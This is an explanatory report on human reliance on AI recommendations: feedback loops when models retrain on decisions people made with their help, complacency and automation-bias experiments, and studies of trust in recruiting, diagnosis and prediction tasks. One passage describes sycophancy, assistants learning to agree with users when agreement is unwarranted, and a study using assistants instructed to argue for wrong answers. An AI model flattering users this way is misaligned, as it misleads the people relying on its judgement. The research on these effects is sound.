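|---|---|
| 65% | 65% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% |

An office that starts with an 85% accurate AI trains its next version on decisions that are 90% accurate. If accuracy changes linearly between the table's rows, the version after that reaches 92.5%, and later ones approach 95%. In an office that starts with a 75% accurate AI, accuracy falls to 70%, then 67.5%, and approaches 65%. Both suppliers can report that each new version matches the handlers' latest decisions perfectly. Neither office can make any other comparison without finding out the true answers, so it can't tell whether its AI is getting better or worse.

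Sühr and colleagues then estimated part of such a curve with the knapsack problem, a puzzle in which people choose from 18 items to pack the most value within a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could measure utility exactly, as a percentage of the best possible value. The analysis included 1,289 of the 1,408 participants. Each participant solved ten puzzles, either alone or with recommendations from one of six AI models whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

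In the comparison group, people working alone scored 90.9%. People using the weakest model scored 89.4%, which was far above the model's own score and slightly below that of people working alone, though the gap between the two groups could be chance. People using the strongest model scored 92.6%, about half a point above the model, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers therefore put the stable point at around 92%. Bonuses for better solutions made no detectable difference to people working alone.

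That stable point would have been higher if the same people, using the same models, had always submitted the better solution. Participants could see the value of both their own solution and the AI's, information a claims handler doesn't have, yet they sometimes submitted the worse one. They followed better models more often, but when they departed from a better model, their own solution was more likely to be the worse of the two.

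The study did not test this feedback loop directly, because the researchers trained the six models on synthetic data rather than participants' answers. They acknowledge that models trained on human decisions would probably follow a different path. None of the six models led people to do worse on average than the model itself, so the downward spiral remains a theoretical possibility here. The calculation also assumes that people respond to a given AI the same way after years of use as they did at first. If the handlers start checking less, δ moves towards zero at every level of accuracy, and a mediocre AI can look stable because nobody is correcting it.

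### Simulated feedback loops

Anton Khritankov ran this feedback loop with simulated users in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (2021). An AI estimates house prices from a well-known Boston housing dataset. Each user either sets a price close to the estimate or keeps the real price. The chosen price is added to the dataset, replacing the oldest record, and the AI periodically retrains on the updated data.

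The AI's score rose towards a perfect 1.0 even on data held back for testing. This standard precaution did not help because the test records came from the same pool as the training records, and users had based more and more of the prices in that pool on the AI's earlier estimates.

Two quantities determined whether this happened. *Usage*, *p*, is the share of users who go by the estimate. *Adherence*, *s*, measures how far their prices scatter around it, so a lower value means that people follow the AI more closely. Khritankov suggests suspecting a loop if more than half of users may go by the estimate (*p* > 0.5) and their prices may vary around it by less than the AI's own typical error (*s* < 1). These limits depend on the method. With *p* at 0.75, a simple linear model approached a perfect score when *s* was below 1.25, but a more flexible one did so only when *s* was below 0.5.

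Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) found in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* that the AI's measured error can shrink or grow. When every simulated user copied the prediction exactly, the error shrank towards zero. When every user followed the prediction but their decisions varied widely around it, the error kept growing. When only one in ten used it, the error barely changed. The error was measured against the recorded data, so the near-zero error in the first case meant only that the data had come to consist of the AI's own predictions.

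In a housing market, a self-confirming estimate can still be correct, because if buyers pay what the AI suggests, that becomes the price. But a valid claim remains valid after the claims office refuses it, so a rising score of this kind would hide real errors there.

Khritankov proposes a warning sign that an office could look for in its own data. If the score of a simple baseline method keeps improving as the method is retrained on each new batch of records, the records may be getting easier to predict because they copy earlier predictions, although a month of easy claims would have the same effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* offers a more formal test for changes in data that a model has caused, and the test worked well on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

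The evidence is much firmer for one round of the loop than for many. Experiments with real people show that labels made with an AI's help inflate its score, and builders of real datasets use such labels. The evidence for a climb over repeated rounds comes from mathematics and simulation. None of these studies followed a deployed system through successive retraining on its own users' decisions, so an office cannot use them to estimate how much of its drift in agreement comes from the loop.

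### When the AI moves towards the person

An assistant trained on users' ratings will also learn to agree with users if they rate agreement highly. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for an AI's tendency to agree with users when agreement isn't warranted. Personalisation can have a similar effect without flattery. An assistant that has learned from one handler's past decisions will tend to share her blind spots, which also raises *m*.

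She learns very little from agreement of this kind. Suppose she and an AI are each right on 90% of yes-or-no claims and make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right about 98.8% of the time, so a match is a good reason for confidence. If the AI merely repeats her opinion, they agree on every claim but are right on only 90%. Such matches could still reinforce the trust loop described earlier.

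People seem to like an AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled AI systems. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. Their reasons were more often that it understood them or was easy to talk to than that its advice was objective. If a company trained its assistant on such choices, the assistant would learn to agree with users.

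A three-week experiment in the same research came closer to measuring decisions by asking people whether they intended to act on the AI's advice. People who talked to the affirming AI reported stronger intentions than people who talked to the neutral or challenging one. The difference did not grow over the three weeks, so the result is better evidence of a higher level of agreement than of an upward drift. The AI systems kept no memory of earlier conversations, which rules out personalisation as a cause. Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal advice, and the effect may be weaker for a handler who must justify a refusal to an auditor.

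A blind first reading keeps the handler's judgement independent, but if the assistant can see the view she recorded, sycophancy may lead it to agree with her. An office that wants a second opinion needs to get the assistant's answer before showing it her view, and to phrase the question so that it doesn't reveal what she thinks, for example by asking "Is this repair estimate reasonable?" rather than "This estimate looks inflated, doesn't it?"

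## Experiments on checking a reliable machine

In an experiment, researchers choose when the machine fails and record what people examine before accepting its recommendations. An office seldom knows which of its AI's recommendations were wrong or what its staff looked at first. Much of this research comes from aviation and process control, where people supervise an automated system while doing other work.

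### Constant and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine meant to detect malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

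After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. Because the comparison was between constant and changing reliability, high reliability alone doesn't explain the result. Changing reliability may remind people to keep checking, since they have just seen the routine get worse. If so, people may scrutinize an AI less when it makes the same number of mistakes every week than when the number varies.

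Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. The lapses therefore depended on other tasks competing for their attention. A claims handler who reviews recommendations between phone calls is at greater risk of missing errors than a colleague who only reviews recommendations, even if both see the same AI and claims.

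People also differ in how readily their attention slips. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 2001 experiment in which 40 students did a similar set of tasks. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency potential were worse at monitoring the automated system. They were also worse at the manual tracking task, so the questionnaire may partly have identified people who did less well at everything.

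### Scoring checks against what a diagnosis requires

The AutoCAMS experiments measure what people looked at, which avoids Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed failure doesn't prove carelessness. A participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system with the help of an automated aid. When something breaks, the aid raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the repair steps. To verify the diagnosis, the participant has to click on particular tank levels, flow rates or graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers know which readings are needed to verify each diagnosis, and they score the share that the participant opened before ordering a repair, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

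*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed data from 23 engineering students who had first practised finding faults by hand. The researchers warned all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Of the 14 faults in the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled 11 correctly, failed to report two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

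Participants opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was always right. When it was later wrong, 74% of them ordered the repair it recommended, which is a commission error. Those who caught the mistake had opened 89% of the relevant readings during those nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. How much participants checked while the aid was right therefore predicted who would notice the error, although the careful checkers may also have been better at diagnosing faults.

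The share of readings that participants opened did not detectably fall over those nine faults. With 23 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline, but the complacency it found looks more like a level of checking that people settled on early than a gradual decline. An office could have the same problem from the first week and still have a flat agreement rate.

Commission error rates vary widely even within this one simulation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites another AutoCAMS experiment in which only 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how many wrong recommendations a real workforce would accept.

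Manzey and his co-authors tested whether people check less when the machine does more of the work, using 56 students and three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis, one added the repair steps, and one carried out the steps once the participant approved them. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three versions. By contrast, in earlier research they discuss, pilots whose aid was wrong about ice on the aircraft did worse if it also recommended a response than if it only identified where the ice was. Hiding the recommendation and showing only the evidence may therefore help in some jobs, but it does not reliably solve the problem.

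### Looking but not seeing

About a fifth of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway, or they may have looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The researchers treat both as separate from incomplete checking, which is the only one of the three that a record of clicks can identify.

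This limits what an office can learn from its software logs. Suppose a handler opened 500 of 1,000 claim files in a month but took nothing in from 100 of those she opened. If the AI errs in 8% of claims and a real check catches 70% of the errors, an office relying on the log would estimate that she caught 28 errors, when she actually caught about 22. The log is more useful as evidence of neglect, because she can't have checked a claim without opening its file, assuming the evidence is found only there.

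What would help also depends on why the check failed. A handler who sees an inflated repair estimate but trusts the AI over her own judgement may need better information about when it goes wrong. If she scrolls past the estimate, she needs a reason to read it. Having to enter the amount herself before approving the claim might give her one, though the program still influenced Berzak and colleagues' reviewers despite word-by-word approval.

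### Training with failures

The 2008 experiment also tested whether seeing an aid fail makes people more careful. During training, about half the participants used an aid that missed two of ten faults, while the others used one that reported all ten. Everyone received the same warning about possible failures.

When the aid first failed to report a fault in the test, 80% of the people who had trained with the perfect version did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state. Only 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training made this omission error. They looked at about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was showing, compared with 14 for the group trained with the perfect version. By the second unreported fault, the gap in omission errors had narrowed to 22% against 18%, apparently because the first failure in the test had taught the group trained with the perfect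 version that the aid could miss faults.

The training did not reduce commission errors, as people who had learned that the aid could miss a fault were just as likely to accept its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found the opposite pattern. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. In both cases, participants learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. For an insurer whose AI both recommends decisions and flags missing documents, practice with wrong refusals would probably not teach handlers to look for missing documents that the AI had failed to flag.

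*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because practice with failures greatly reduced one kind of lapse. The warning alone was clearly not enough, since everyone received it and most people still accepted the wrong diagnosis. But every group was warned, so we can't tell whether the warning helped a little.

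Failures don't make everyone cautious again. Manzey and colleagues found in a second experiment that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did, which agrees with the models of trust described earlier. But Gawron reports a study in which pilots could let an automated aid sort letters from numbers while they did another task, and a third of them kept using it throughout a period when it was failing.

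### When errors are rare

As an AI improves, the person checking it has fewer errors to find, and research on visual search suggests that this makes each error easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and answer that nothing is there.

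Some of that effect may be specific to fast, repetitive searching. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the extra misses largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that misses persisted with harder images resembling luggage X-rays, even when people could correct themselves. A claims handler has minutes rather than seconds and can reread the file, so hasty answers should matter less in her work. But she starts with a recommended answer, which the people searching for tools did not have. The effect probably runs in the same direction for her, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

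Even a strong effect of this kind would not usually outweigh the benefit of a more accurate AI. Suppose the handler checks every claim and catches 70% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong on 8% of claims, errors get through in 2.4% of them. If the AI's error rate then halves to 4%, her catch rate would have to fall below 40% before more errors got through. The errors that remain may be harder to find, however.

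### A model in which a better AI gives worse decisions

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions in another way, by weakening the incentive to make an effort. In his model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate who is either strong or weak. The AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Scores of strong candidates have the density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹, and scores of weak ones *a*·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹, where *a* measures the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the scores carry no information about the candidate, and as *a* grows they concentrate near 1 for strong candidates and near 0 for weak ones.

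If *p* is the share of strong candidates, a recruiter who sees the score *s* should believe that the candidate is strong with probability

*P* = *p*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / [*p*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹]

She can decide from that probability alone, or she can investigate at a cost *C* and always get the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she investigates only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so she investigates fewer candidates.

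The table shows this for an invented case in which half the candidates are strong and *C* is 0.1, with rows for *a* = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| AI's own accuracy | Decisions made without investigating | Agreement rate | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 20% | 76% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 89.1% | 98.4% |
| 93.8% | 80% | 94.9% | 98.9% |

Replacing the 75% accurate AI with the 87.5% accurate one raises people's agreement with its recommendations by 13 percentage points but makes their final decisions slightly less accurate. With a near-perfect AI, decision accuracy would approach 100% again, so the relationship between AI accuracy and decision accuracy is U-shaped.

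With the better AI, the recruiter investigates 39 fewer cases in every 100 and makes 0.6 more errors. By her own values, this is a very good trade. If the employer values her time as much as she does, it is worse off only if it values a correct decision more than seven times as highly as she does.

The U-shape also depends on investigation always giving the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that if people could investigate and still be wrong, the curve would look more like a J, with the best AI giving better results than no AI. Because of the same assumption, recruiters in the model who underestimate the AI investigate more, which can only improve their decisions. In the claims example, by contrast, a handler who checked everything overturned correct recommendations in 4.4% of cases.

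### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 resumes and chose which candidates to interview for a software engineering job, judging only their mathematical ability. He built the resumes from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

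Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to an almost perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Everyone judged the first four resumes alone, and the AI groups saw recommendations for the next eight. After each of these twelve decisions, recruiters learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 resumes, which they judged without feedback, as most people do at work. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

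| Measure | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per resume | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

These figures add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI. The accuracy score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

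Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each resume than those with no AI, and about eleven seconds longer than those with the 85% AI. The 85% group took about as long as people working alone, so the better AI did not make them work noticeably less. The evidence is stronger that an obviously fallible AI made people work harder. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of a resume did not differ reliably between the groups, so a click log would have missed the change in effort.

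The effect on accuracy is much less certain. When answers were scored only as correct or incorrect, the groups with the 75% and 85% AIs differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On the ten-point score, the difference was borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 when the analysis also accounts for experience and initial accuracy). The well-known claim that recruiters did better with the worse AI therefore depends on the ten-point score, which includes their confidence.

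Recruiters with the 85% AI would also have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have made them right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. They overrode about 26% of its recommendations. For their accuracy to end up 11 points below the AI's, they must have overridden correct recommendations in roughly 18% of cases and corrected wrong ones in only 8%. Their main problem was choosing badly when to disagree, and agreeing more often would have helped unless they could learn to choose better.

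Recruiters overrode 47% of the 75% AI's recommendations and finished with about the AI's own accuracy. By the same calculation, they corrected nearly all of its errors and overturned about as many correct recommendations. People who are right only 72% of the time on their own would be unlikely to find almost every error, so the figures for following the AI should be read with some caution.

Dell'Acqua ran a further analysis to show that accuracy fell because recruiters followed the 85% AI more often. The analysis used the random assignment to estimate the effect of following the AI, and showed a weak negative effect on the ten-point score and almost none on correct decisions. The method assumes that the AI's quality affects accuracy only by changing how often people follow it. That is doubtful, because a recruiter who accepts the same number of recommendations from a better AI will be right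 more often.

More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. It raised correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among those who reported considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the rest, but the smaller group's estimate is too imprecise to establish a real difference. Experienced recruiters gained less from the almost perfect AI, apparently because they kept trusting their own judgement when they should have deferred to the AI.

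### From a few hours to several years

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants spent two hours in the simulator, and the recruiters worked for about an hour. Even in that hour, recruiters with the 75% AI went from spending about 33 seconds on each resume in the first half of the main task to 28 in the second, while their accuracy stayed about the same. They may have been getting tired or getting quicker at the job. Over a year, tiredness would come and go but a faster way of working could last, so predicting a year's behaviour from the first hour would be little better than guessing.

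Another difficulty is that in the AutoCAMS group that had trained with the perfect aid, omission errors fell from 80% to 22% after the aid's first failure. Someone who has used an AI for three years has probably seen it fail many times, so the 80% figure may describe a new employee, or someone using a new version that has not yet failed, better than it describes an experienced employee.

Experiments also have to make failures frequent enough to measure their effects. The AutoCAMS participants met three in 100 minutes. Suppose a handler decides 1,000 claims a month, checks one in ten, and catches 70% of the errors in those she checks. If the AI errs in 1% of claims, she will notice a mistake about once every six weeks. If each mistake made her careful only for an afternoon, it would have little effect over those six weeks, but if she remembered it for months, she could keep checking all year.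 An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how long the effect of a failure lasts.

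## Experiments on taking AI advice repeatedly

Researchers varied the machine's reliability in the simulators and the recruiting experiment. Lu and Yin instead tested whether agreement itself makes people rely on an AI. They built three models that were equally accurate but agreed with people to very different degrees, then measured how readily people followed each one.

### Equal accuracy, unequal agreement

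Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In a pilot study, 315 people had made such predictions and rated their confidence. Lu and Yin used the results to choose the first 20 questions of the main experiment. They picked questions that pilot participants felt sure about and that at least 80% answered the same way. The majority was right on 14 of these questions and wrong on six.

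Each of the 301 participants worked with one of the three models. Each model answered 14 of the 20 questions (70%) correctly, but which 14 varied by model.

| How often the model gave the majority's answer | Correct answers where the majority was right (14 questions) | Correct answers where the majority was wrong (6 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 6 |
| 70% | 11 | 3 |
| 100% | 14 | 0 |

Participants answered each question, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Nobody told them whether they or the model was right. Their first answers matched the three models' predictions in 45%, 67% and 90% of cases.

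Participants then answered ten more questions, which Lu and Yin had chosen because people were unsure about them. The three models now made identical predictions, yet people followed the high-agreement model more. The groups differed significantly in agreement rate (*p* = 0.027) and switch fraction (*p* = 0.006). The effect was moderate. Lu and Yin found a standardised difference of 0.49 in the switch fraction. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the 90% group would score higher than a random person from the 45% group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For the agreement rate, the figure is about 60%.

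People who had agreed with their model more often also followed it more when it was wrong. They rated it more accurate, competent and reliable, although it was no more accurate than the other models.

In the table, the model that agreed with people least was right on all six questions that the majority got wrong. Someone who gave the majority's answers but knew when to follow this model could have answered all 20 questions correctly. People relied most on the model that always agreed with the majority, which made the same six mistakes and so could correct none of them. If an office retrained an AI on its handlers' decisions, the AI would come to resemble that model, so retraining could raise both trust and agreement without making the AI more accurate.

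### When people learn how accurate the AI is

In their second experiment, Lu and Yin gave 466 people the same questions. This time the models gave the majority's answer on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 questions, and were right on either 50% or 80%. Before the last ten questions, the researchers told participants their model's accuracy so far, but not which answers had been wrong.

People who learned that their model was 80% accurate followed it more than people who learned that theirs was 50% accurate. How often the model had agreed with them no longer made a detectable difference. Among people with an 80% accurate model, those who had agreed with it more often switched to its answers slightly less, but this difference could be due to chance.

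Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate may have begun to doubt themselves. That doubt would have been reasonable, because someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model on only half of a set of yes-or-no questions can be right on at most 70% of them. The maximum rises to 100% for someone who agrees with the model on 80% of the questions.

An insurer could use this result by telling handlers how accurate its AI is. It would have to measure that accuracy on claims whose correct answers were established independently, because scoring the AI against decisions made with its help would inflate the figure and encourage handlers to rely on it too much. An overall figure can also hide errors concentrated in one type of claim. Fer and colleagues point out that an AI with a 90% success rate may still be systematically wrong about one class of case.

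### Disagreements people feel sure about

Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Participants again received no information about accuracy. Among people who agreed with the model mostly on questions they felt sure about, those who also felt sure when they disagreed with it later relied on it less than those who felt unsure when they disagreed. Among people who agreed mostly on questions they felt unsure about, confidence in the disagreements made no detectable difference to later reliance.

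This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment. Lu and Yin had intended every group to agree with its model about equally often, but the groups differed. The researchers therefore analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with their model on at most eight of the first 12 questions. Excluding people for something the experiment influenced can make the remaining groups less comparable.

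If the pattern is real, people could trust one AI more than another with the same error rate. A claims handler might forgive an AI that misjudges complicated liability disputes, where she is unsure herself, but lose confidence in one that occasionally refuses a plainly valid claim for a broken windscreen.

### What the experiments leave out of the loop

Lu and Yin's first experiment is good evidence that agreement leads to reliance, which is one link in the trust loop. It doesn't test whether people then check predictions less, because participants had to answer every question themselves before they saw the prediction.

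The experiment also didn't test whether the loop continues. Lu and Yin varied the agreement between the model and people's own first answers, but for the loop to continue, agreement that comes from deferring to the AI would also have to increase trust.

A real feedback loop can also fade out. Suppose that every ten points of extra agreement in one month cause two extra points in the next. An initial rise of ten points would then add 2 points, then 0.4, then 0.08, for a total of about 2.5. Agreement would keep climbing towards 100% only if each extra point caused at least one more. Lu and Yin needed a gap of 45 points in earlier agreement to produce a moderate difference in reliance. In an office where agreement rises from 90% to 97%, the effect would probably be much smaller.

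### Agreement can also make people more confident in themselves

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test and found a much smaller effect on reliance. They asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. They recruited 862 people and kept the 493 who passed the attention checks.

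Each participant judged two sets of 15 cases. Ten of the first 15 were hard cases on which two equally accurate models disagreed. The researchers switched between the models so that the algorithm matched the participant's own answer on nine, five or one of those ten. Only some participants learned the true outcome after each of the first 15 cases.

The algorithm's earlier agreement with people had practically no effect on how often they agreed with it in the second 15 cases. Among people who received no feedback, the switch fraction was about nine percentage points higher when the algorithm had matched their answers five times rather than once. The evidence for this difference was weak overall but stronger in the hard cases. Matching people nine times instead of five did not increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that nearly always agreed may have seemed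 redundant.

Agreement made people more confident in their own predictions, but only if they received no feedback. Among those people, confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale in the group matched five times than in the group matched once.

At least two things could explain why the effect on reliance was smaller than in Lu and Yin's experiment. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases people were unsure about, where a match is weaker evidence that the algorithm is good. They had also told participants that its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that defendants it rated at 70% were rearrested about 70% of the time. People who knew this had less need to judge the algorithm by how often it agreed with them.

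Agreement may also affect reliance in two opposite ways. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the original results of the 240-person experiment that the same researchers later reanalysed in *The Belief Update Gate*. In each task, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or use the AI's answer. Their odds of using the AI's answer were about 21% higher when their belief in its accuracy was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was ten points higher. If agreement raised both by similar amounts, the two effects would largely cancel out. A handler whom the AI keeps agreeing with could become more confident in both the AI and herself, and still override it about as often as before.

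In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, seeing outcomes affected people's reliance on the algorithm more than how often it had matched their earlier answers. Among people whose answers it had rarely matched, agreement with the algorithm in the second 15 cases was 76% for those who saw no outcomes and 66% for those who did. The models were right about two thirds of the time, so people who saw outcomes would have seen many mistakes.

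### Assistants that are always wrong

Lu and Yin's first experiment kept accuracy constant and varied agreement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did the opposite. University students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In every group, it supported the student's own answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

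The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Final question and feedback | Assistant previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, feedback after each answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct, feedback after each answer | 67% | not tested | 21% |
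| Student sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment and are a better test of feedback's effect, because the researchers assigned feedback at random.

Students who received feedback relied much more on an assistant that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, students who had just heard four arguments for wrong answers were not detectably less likely to follow the fifth than students who had heard four arguments for correct ones. Even so, they seemed to suspect the always-wrong assistant, because in the second experiment they rated it as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

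In the first experiment, students who received feedback came to rely more on the always-right assistant and less on the other two over the first four conversations. When the always-right assistant disagreed with students, the share who adopted its answer rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. That share fell from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong assistant and from 77% to 54% for the half-right one. Without feedback, reliance did not change systematically.

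After four of the always-wrong assistant's errors had been exposed, 61% of students still adopted its answer to the final question. These students had been very unsure of their first answers, which makes the result less extreme than it sounds. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students in this experiment would have switched on the final question by chance.

Together with Lu and Yin's first experiment, these results suggest that people without feedback respond more to whether an AI agrees with them than to whether it is accurate. The counting loop depends on this habit. But the results give little support to the idea that reliance then rises. Students relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and without feedback their reliance stayed about the same. If an office's staff behaved this way, their agreement rate would be high from the first week and stay flat.

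Students in the third experiment were also more likely to adopt the AI's answer if they had a conversation with the assistant. Across all conditions, 42% of these students adopted its answer to the final question, compared with 17% of those who got only a one-line message stating the answer. If an insurer replaced a simple "refuse" flag with an assistant that argues for refusal, agreement could jump even if the recommendations were no more accurate.

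### How trust changes over many cases

In the 240-person experiment, the AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about images. Participants did ten tasks of each kind, in varying order, and carried part of their opinion of the AI from one kind to the next, although the kinds were unrelated. When they believed its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one set, they tended to believe it was about three points higher at the start of the next. A handler whose AI writes good letters to customers may therefore at first trust its fraud warnings more than she should.

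Participants revised their opinions most often at the start of each set. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that about 37% of belief reports changed after each of the first three tasks, compared with roughly 29% to 33% after later ones. The Beta models predict such a slowdown. The AI's failures prompted a change slightly more often than equally surprising successes did.

In Fer and colleagues' experiment with images of soldiers, trust varied more during the first session, which also suggests that trust settles early. The researchers aimed to predict people's trust ratings and do not report whether reliance rose or fell.

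Participants in that experiment got feedback a day after each session, which is closer to office life than instant feedback is. Some were told how many errors they and the AI had made. Adding a running comparison of the two error counts to the researchers' model did not help it predict trust. It is hard to tell whether this means delayed feedback about errors had little effect, because participants in the other groups never saw the counts.

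Kahr and colleagues have also studied people who use AI advice repeatedly and, according to Biswas and colleagues, found that the model's accuracy and people's earlier experience with it both strongly affect how much they rely on it.

If trust usually settles within the first few sessions, a slow rise in agreement over a year probably has some other cause, such as a growing workload or changes in the AI. This inference is uncertain because participants in both experiments received regular feedback. Trust might take much longer to settle among handlers who seldom learn whether the AI was right.

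Trust can still strongly affect how people respond to AI advice from one case to the next. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients. They made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

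These figures compare moments of high and low trust, so they don't show whether the doctors relied on the AI more over time. The researchers also didn't set the doctors' trust at random, so a doctor who was less sure of their medical knowledge might both trust the AI more and accept more of its mistakes.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested ways of adapting the AI's behavior to users' trust. In some versions, the AI gave reasons against its own recommendation when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not the rejection of good advice. An office would struggle to time such measures from its logs, because the researchers could not accurately predict whether people's trust was high or low from the interactions alone.

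### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

Professionals can also rely on an AI too little. Researchers hired 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). For some patients, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers used the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

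The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since their own estimates moved towards its estimates. Seeing the AI's estimates improved their diagnoses when those estimates were very confident and made them worse when they were uncertain.

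Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

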